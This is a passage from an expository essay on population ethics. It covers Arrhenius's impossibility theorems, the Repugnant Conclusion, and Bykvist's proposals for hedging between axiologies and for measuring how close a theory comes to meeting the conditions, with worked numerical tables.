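The range theory loses this escape if the original ten people rise from 100 to 101 when the thousand newcomers arrive. Under what Arrhenius calls Dominance Addition, the result is better if everyone already there gains and the newcomers have good lives. But at v = 5 the new population scores −3,040 against 950 for A, so it is not better on the range theory. Given only transitivity, Dominance Addition and Inequality Aversion together imply the Repugnant Conclusion, whether or not all populations are comparable. Arrhenius grants that an egalitarian might reject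 Dominance Addition because the newcomers introduce inequality.

Parfit came to hope that imprecise comparisons would block such arguments. He first traced the imprecision to differences in the number of people, much as range theories do, and later to a conflict between the quality of people's lives and the quantity of well-being. The later proposal could apply even to populations of equal size, such as A+ and Z. Arrhenius doubts that it works, because two populations could contain all the same best things in life and differ only in how evenly the suffering is spread. No conflict of values would then make the comparison imprecise.

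### The 2011 theorem

The paradox shows that three particular conditions clash. An impossibility theorem proves that no population axiology whatever can satisfy all of a list of plausible conditions. Earlier theorems in population ethics required a theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, so anyone willing to accept that conclusion, as Bykvist advised Broome to do, could shrug them off. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, closes this exit with a condition that is harder to reject. The theorem, his sixth, uses these five:

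- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority:** giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones is at least as good as making one other person slightly better off.
- **Non-Elitism:** a slight loss to one of the best-off people can be made up for by raising enough worse-off people to her new level.
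- **Weak Non-Sadism:** there is some number of bad lives, at some level, such that adding any number of good lives instead is at least as good.
- **Weak Quality Addition:** adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

The proof leads through a circle of populations. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are the lowest good levels.

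1. A large crowd at levels 1 and 2 is at least as good as some excellent lives with a great many lives at level 1, by repeated use of Non-Elitism.
2. That population is at least as good as the same excellent lives with a number of bad lives in place of the level-1 crowd, by Weak Non-Sadism.
3. This is at least as good as a population in which the bad lives have risen to level 3 and some of the excellent ones have fallen to level 3, by repeated use of General Non-Extreme Priority.
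4. That in turn is at least as good as a large crowd in which everyone is at level 3, by Weak Quality Addition together with General Non-Extreme Priority.
5. But the crowd at level 3 is better than the crowd at levels 1 and 2, which is the same size, by Egalitarian Dominance.

The population in the first step would have to be better than itself. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, Thornley notes that the proof needs a slightly stronger version of Weak Quality Addition, in which the number of terrible lives is the same whatever the background population. He still finds this version compelling.

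Total utilitarianism fails at the fourth step. A thousand people at 100 add 100,000 to the total, while ten people at −100 and 102,000 people at 1 add 101,000, and enough people at 1 would outweigh any amount of misery. A critical level of 5 fails at the second step, however mild the misery. One person at −1 scores −6, which is higher than the −8 for two people at 1. The range from 0 to 5 fails at both steps. Its two ends rank the additions in opposite orders, so it makes them incommensurable where the condition requires "at least as good". All three theories satisfy the remaining conditions, which compare only populations of equal size, because each theory ranks such populations by their total.

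Giving up completeness, the assumption that any two populations can be ranked, therefore does not avoid Arrhenius's theorems, which do not rely on it. The neutral range would satisfy the two conditions it violates if they were weakened to require only "not worse". But Weak Non-Sadism would then no longer imply that adding good lives is at least as good as adding even a single bad one, and a theory of value should imply this.

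The theorem assumes that a finite chain of slight differences connects any two levels of well-being. Steps 1, 3 and 4 need such a chain to move from excellent lives to poor ones. Teruji Thomas and Carlson showed that a theory can satisfy all five conditions if no such chain exists. On the simplest theory of this kind, each life has an amount of higher goods, such as autonomy and love, and an amount of lower goods, such as sensual pleasure. We compare populations by their total of higher goods and use lower goods only to break ties. No number of contented oysters then outweighs one life like Joseph Haydn's. This theory keeps the critical level at zero, as Bykvist recommended, and still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but a single number can no longer represent how good a life is.

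Thornley argues that the escape fails once we consider risk. Even someone who thinks that no amount of pleasure can outweigh one person's loss of autonomy should accept that enough pleasure for others can outweigh a tiny increase in her risk of losing it, say one chance in 10¹⁰⁰. Repeating that trade 10¹⁰⁰ times turns the risk into a certainty and restores the missing link in the chain. To resist this argument, a defender of higher goods must hold that no amount of lower goods, for any number of people, justifies even that much extra risk. Every real choice that affects who will exist involves risk, so a theory confined to outcomes that are certain would not apply to those choices. Bykvist's later question of how to choose when no theory meets every condition also involves risk.

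## 2013 to 2024: Bykvist on choosing when no theory meets every condition

Climate policy affects how many people will live, and governments cannot put it off until philosophers agree on a population axiology. Bykvist (2024), in *Escaping the Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, asks what to do in the meantime, given that no theory meets every plausible condition. He lists five reactions:

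1. Despair, and conclude that population ethics is inconsistent.
2. Deny that the theorems matter for what we should do.
3. Drop one of the conditions.
4. Hedge, by spreading one's confidence over several theories and weighing what each implies.
5. Look for the theory that comes closest to meeting all the conditions.

Bykvist would despair only if nothing else worked. Ideally we would drop a condition, and in 2007 he told Broome to drop the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion. But that advice was for someone with Broome's utilitarian commitments, and in 2024 Bykvist writes that many of us do not know which condition to give up.

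### Do the theorems matter only to utilitarians?

Samuel Scheffler argued in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) that we can work out our reasons to care about future people without a population axiology, and so can sidestep the impossibility theorems. In a 2023 research seminar, *Who should care about impossibility theorems in population ethics?*, Bykvist called this a serious misunderstanding and argued that the theorems are a problem for every reasonable moral view.

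The 2024 paper gives some of the reasons. Nobody should be indifferent to making future lives miserable or barely worth living. Rights and duties to our contemporaries matter too, but if everything else is equal, the well-being of future people determines what we should do. Arrhenius has also stated a theorem in terms of what people ought to do and what is permissible, without mentioning the value of populations.

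The case against Scheffler depends mainly on Arrhenius's restatement, because Scheffler agrees that we have reasons to care about future people and denies only that we need a ranking of populations to find them. How serious a problem the restatement poses depends on whether its conditions are as plausible for obligations as the original conditions are for value. Broome, for example, treats obligations and value differently in discussing the intuition of neutrality.

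### Hedging between theories

In *Evaluative uncertainty, environmental ethics, and consequentialism* (2013), Bykvist had already asked what to do if one takes the risk of human extinction seriously but is unsure how bad extinction would be. Some philosophers thought consequentialists could answer only by radically revising their theory to account for the agent's evidence about value. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism*, a later essay, describes Bykvist's solution, which separates morality from rationality. On this view, someone unsure what she morally ought to do can still ask what it would be rational to do, given her confidence in each moral view, and there is no further moral question to answer.

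He took this approach to population ethics in a 2022 chapter. The 2024 paper illustrates it with the Mere Addition Paradox, where A has a few excellent lives, A+ adds many modest ones, and Z is a large, equal population of modest lives. For most of the paper Bykvist uses strong versions of the three conditions. Mere Addition requires A+ to be better than A, Non-Anti-Egalitarianism requires Z to be better than A+, and avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion requires A to be better than Z. Each theory in his table meets two of them:

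| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of A+ | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Value of Z | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Condition violated | Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion | Mere Addition | Non-Anti-Egalitarianism |

One way to hedge is to multiply a population's value under each theory by one's credence, or degree of confidence, in that theory and add up the results. With equal credences, all three populations have an expected value of 1. Credences of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give expected values of 1 for A, 1.25 for A+ and 1.5 for Z, so Z is best. Credences of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give 1, 0.2 and 0.6, so A is best.

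The best option may not be the one that the most credible theory ranks first. With credences of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35, A+ scores 1.25 and Z only 1.2, although Theory 1 is the most credible and ranks Z first. Bykvist thinks this is the right result, because following one's favourite theory can mean ignoring a nearly as credible theory on which far more is at stake. But he doesn't endorse expected value without limits. Without limits, a tiny credence that brushing one's teeth causes an enormous disaster could be a reason not to brush them.

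Hedging also requires the numbers in different columns to be on the same scale. Multiplying Theory 2's values by four changes neither its ranking of the populations nor the ratios between its value differences. But with credences of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, A now scores 1.75 and beats Z, which scores 1.5. Unless something fixes the scale, the choice between A and Z is arbitrary.

Broome is among those who think that value cannot be compared across theories. Total utilitarianism measures value in units of well-being and average utilitarianism in well-being per person, so averaging the two would be like averaging a distance and a speed. Bykvist accepts that very different theories may be incomparable, but not that all theories are. Hedonists and preference utilitarians, for instance, disagree about what is good for people but use the same notion of goodness.

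The dispute over the critical level looks like one of the easier cases, because total and critical-level utilitarianism agree about how much better one population is than another of the same size. This gives them a natural common scale.

### What large numbers do to a hedge

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show that maximising expected value strongly favours total utilitarianism when populations are large. Suppose everyone alive has welfare 100 and we can add one person with welfare 1. For a total utilitarian, the addition is worth 1 whatever the population size. For an average utilitarian, it lowers the value of a population of N people by 99/(N + 1), which approaches zero as N grows. If we treat one unit of value as equal in both theories, someone with 99 per cent credence in the average view and 1 per cent in the total view should favour adding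 the person once N exceeds 9,800. A different conversion between the units would change that figure, but some population would still be large enough.

Greaves and Ord also consider a small sacrifice to reduce the risk of extinction. They suppose that humanity can expect another million years with seven billion people in each century, and that giving up 0.1 per cent of the present generation's lifetime well-being would cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The total view then favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view that counts only existing people opposes it. The total view prevails much less easily under some other ways of matching the two views' scales.

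Strictly speaking, a blend of the total and critical-level views prevails in large populations. Greaves and Ord show that spreading credence over several critical levels is equivalent to putting it all on their average, weighted by credence. So someone with 80 per cent credence in a critical level of 0 and 20 per cent in a level of 5 should choose as if the level were 1.

This brings back Bykvist's 2007 dilemma, because a level of 1 still leads to the Sadistic Conclusion and to a close relative of the Repugnant Conclusion. A person who finds Bykvist's case for zero convincing but not certain will therefore sometimes have to choose misery over good lives. She can avoid this only by having no credence in positive levels or by giving up expected value in such cases. Greaves and Ord leave out incomplete rankings, so they don't show how to hedge when one of the theories has a neutral range.

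### Measuring how far a theory falls short

Since comparing values across theories is controversial, Bykvist turns to how close each theory comes to meeting the conditions. Geoff Brennan had proposed this idea in 2015 for Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for turning individual rankings into a social ranking meets every condition on a short list. Brennan compares the problem to that of a shopper who wants ten bananas and seven apples a week but can't afford them all. The shopper should normally buy fewer of each rather than give up one fruit altogether. For each condition, Brennan would identify the value it is supposed to promote and measure how far a theory falls below some threshold of that value.

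Bykvist doubts that each condition has a single underlying value. Egalitarians, total utilitarians and average utilitarians can all accept Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, for different reasons. It is also unclear why there should be a threshold, or where it would lie. His most serious objection is that the conditions were meant to limit how we trade off values. Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion holds that no number of lives barely worth living can make up for the loss of excellent lives, so asking for the best trade-off between quality and quantity just restates the original problem.

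A simpler measure is the proportion of cases in which a theory violates a condition. Bykvist keeps this as one factor, but the proportion alone doesn't reflect how serious each violation is. For example, if A should be better than Z, a theory that ranks them equally seems closer to the truth than one that ranks Z higher.

The distance measure that John Kemeny published in 1959 captures this difference. It represents a ranking as a set of ordered pairs, with (x, y) in the set if x is at least as good as y. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that belong to one set but not the other. "A is better than Z" gives only (A, Z), "they are equally good" gives (A, Z) and (Z, A), and "Z is better" gives only (Z, A). So the distance from "A is better" to a tie is 1, and the distance to "Z is better" is 2.

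Bykvist applies the measure only to the pairs that a condition ranks. If he compared a theory's whole ranking with every ranking that meets the condition, even a theory that met it perfectly would count as some distance from it. He then adds up the distances for all the conditions.

There are 13 ways to rank A, A+ and Z if we allow ties. The three rankings with a single reversal score 2, the seven with at least one tie score 3, and the three with two reversals score 4. Bykvist doesn't apply the measure to his old dispute with Broome, but it is easy to do so with ten people at 100 for A, a thousand more at 1 for A+, and 1,010 people at 3 for Z:

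| Ranking, best first | Mere Addition | Non-Anti-Egalitarianism | Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z, A+, A (total utilitarianism) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A, Z, A+ (critical level of 5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A+, A, Z | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A and A+ equal, then Z | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| All three equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Z, A, A+ (critical level of 1.5) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

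In this case, the measure does not settle the choice between critical levels of 0 and 5. It does count against a compromise of 1.5, which is high enough that adding the newcomers in A+ is a loss, but too low to keep Z below A.

Bykvist concludes that closeness rules out every theory with ties among these populations, including the view that adding people makes no difference to value. Most of this result doesn't depend on Kemeny's numbers. Ranking A and A+ equal, with Z below them, does worse on Mere Addition than ranking A+ first, A second and Z third, and no better on the other conditions. Similar comparisons eliminate every ranking except the three with a single reversal and the one on which all three populations are equal. Kemeny's numbers are needed only to rule out the equal ranking, because its three ties count as 3 and a single reversal counts as 2. If a reversal counted more than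 three times as much as a tie, the equal ranking would come closest.

### How much depends on the conditions

Among the three remaining rankings, each population comes first once, second once and last once. Majority voting among them only produces a cycle.

One way to separate them is to undo a simplification and use the usual form of Mere Addition, which requires only that A+ be at least as good as A. For conditions of this kind, Bykvist suggests measuring the distance to the nearest ranking that would satisfy them. A theory that ranks A above A+ is then one step away, since a tie would be enough. The critical level of 5 now scores 1, and every other ranking scores at least 2. Bykvist does not mention this consequence, which is awkward for his earlier advice to Broome. But the critical level loses its sole lead if we also relax the condition on the Repugnant Conclusion, so that it requires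 only that Z not be better than A. Total utilitarianism and complete indifference then also score 1.

The choice of conditions matters just as much. None of the three conditions concerns the Sadistic Conclusion, which was Bykvist's main objection to a positive critical level in 2007. If we add a requirement that two hundred people at 4 be better than ten at −10, total utilitarianism stays at 2 and the theory with a critical level of 5 rises to 4. By contrast, each of these theories violates exactly one of the five conditions in Arrhenius's 2011 theorem.

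Real theories also have to rank many pairs of populations, and Bykvist adds up the distances over all of them. A theory with distances of 0, 1, 1 and 1 in four cases is then better than one with 0, 0, 2 and 2, because its total is 3 rather than 4, although it has more violations. He allows that one could give small deviations more weight. For example, taking the square root of each distance before adding changes the totals to 3 and about 2.8, which reverses the order.

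His result for the 13 rankings extends only to theories that treat every case alike, and the two theories in the dispute with Broome do not. Total utilitarianism puts Z above A only if Z is big enough, and a critical level of 5 conflicts with Mere Addition only if the added lives have welfare below 5. Comparing the two theories fairly would require a way to decide which cases to count and how often.

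### Severity, realism and confidence

Bykvist thinks that the severity of violations matters as well as distance. For example, ranking Z above A is worse if Z doesn't even have more total well-being. Violations also matter less if they involve farfetched cases, partly because our intuitions about such cases are less reliable.

This second factor may help total utilitarianism. Bykvist's example of a farfetched violation is a Z-population so large that it is barely physically possible, whereas a critical level of 5 makes it bad to add even one person at 4. But total utilitarianism can also rank a Z-population of only 200,000 above A, which is not farfetched. Bykvist would weight the measure by both factors, but he has no settled way to weigh severity against realism, or to decide from whose point of view a violation is severe.

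We might also have more confidence in some conditions than in others, and he suggests weighting the distances accordingly. Suppose the weights are 0.9 for Mere Addition, 0.8 for Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and 0.6 for avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. The weighted distance is then 1.2 for total utilitarianism, 1.6 for the ranking A+, A, Z and 1.8 for the critical level of 5. In a single case like this, the closest theory is always the one that violates the condition we trust least, so measuring closeness amounts to dropping that condition.

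The Institute for Futures Studies' *Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2023), a conference programme, summarises evidence about which condition the public trusts least. Malcolm Fairbrother, with Campbell, Bykvist and Arrhenius, asked laypeople to choose between possible futures. Most preferred A to A+. They also preferred A to a large, equal population with a higher total and a lower average, and preferred that population to A+. A critical level of 5 gives the same order, which conflicts only with Mere Addition. The result only weakly supports a positive critical level, because the participants may have disliked the inequality in A+ rather than the addition of modest lives.

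### Where the neutral range fits

For most of the paper Bykvist assumes that any two populations can be ranked, which excludes critical-range utilitarianism. He briefly relaxes this assumption at the end, but does not decide how much a gap in a ranking should count against a theory. A gap seems closer to the required ranking than a reversal, since it doesn't rank the wrong population higher. But it also seems further away than a tie or a reversal, since it means the populations can't be compared.

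The answer affects how well the neutral range scores. A range from 0 to 5 leaves A incommensurable with both A+ and Z, so the theory has two gaps and no reversals. Applied literally, Kemeny's definition gives each gap a penalty of 1, because an incommensurable pair contributes nothing to the set. The range theory would then score 2, the same as total utilitarianism and the critical level of 5. It would do better than both if gaps carried a smaller penalty than ties, and worse if they carried a larger one.

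### How much Bykvist claims

Bykvist calls his progress limited. He admits that he can't rule out a further impossibility theorem about measures of closeness, though he knows of no very general one. For decision-makers who are unsure of their weights, he suggests counting one violation as more distant than another only if it is more distant on every weighting they accept. Broome's vague zone works in the same way, and both leave many comparisons open.

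Arrhenius (2017) is more confident than Bykvist about the closeness approach. In *Climate ethics and future generations*, a project page dated by its grant that also contains the later final report, he says the approach softens the theorems' consequences, because some theories meet the conditions to a higher degree and should take priority as guides to action. Bykvist claims only that his principles give some limited guidance and let us tell decision-makers not to use certain theories.

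He also asks why finding the right measure should be any easier than deciding which condition to drop. He answers that the two tasks overlap. Working out how bad each violation is may convince us that some condition is too demanding. Even a failed search for a measure could change our confidence in the conditions, which would be useful for hedging.
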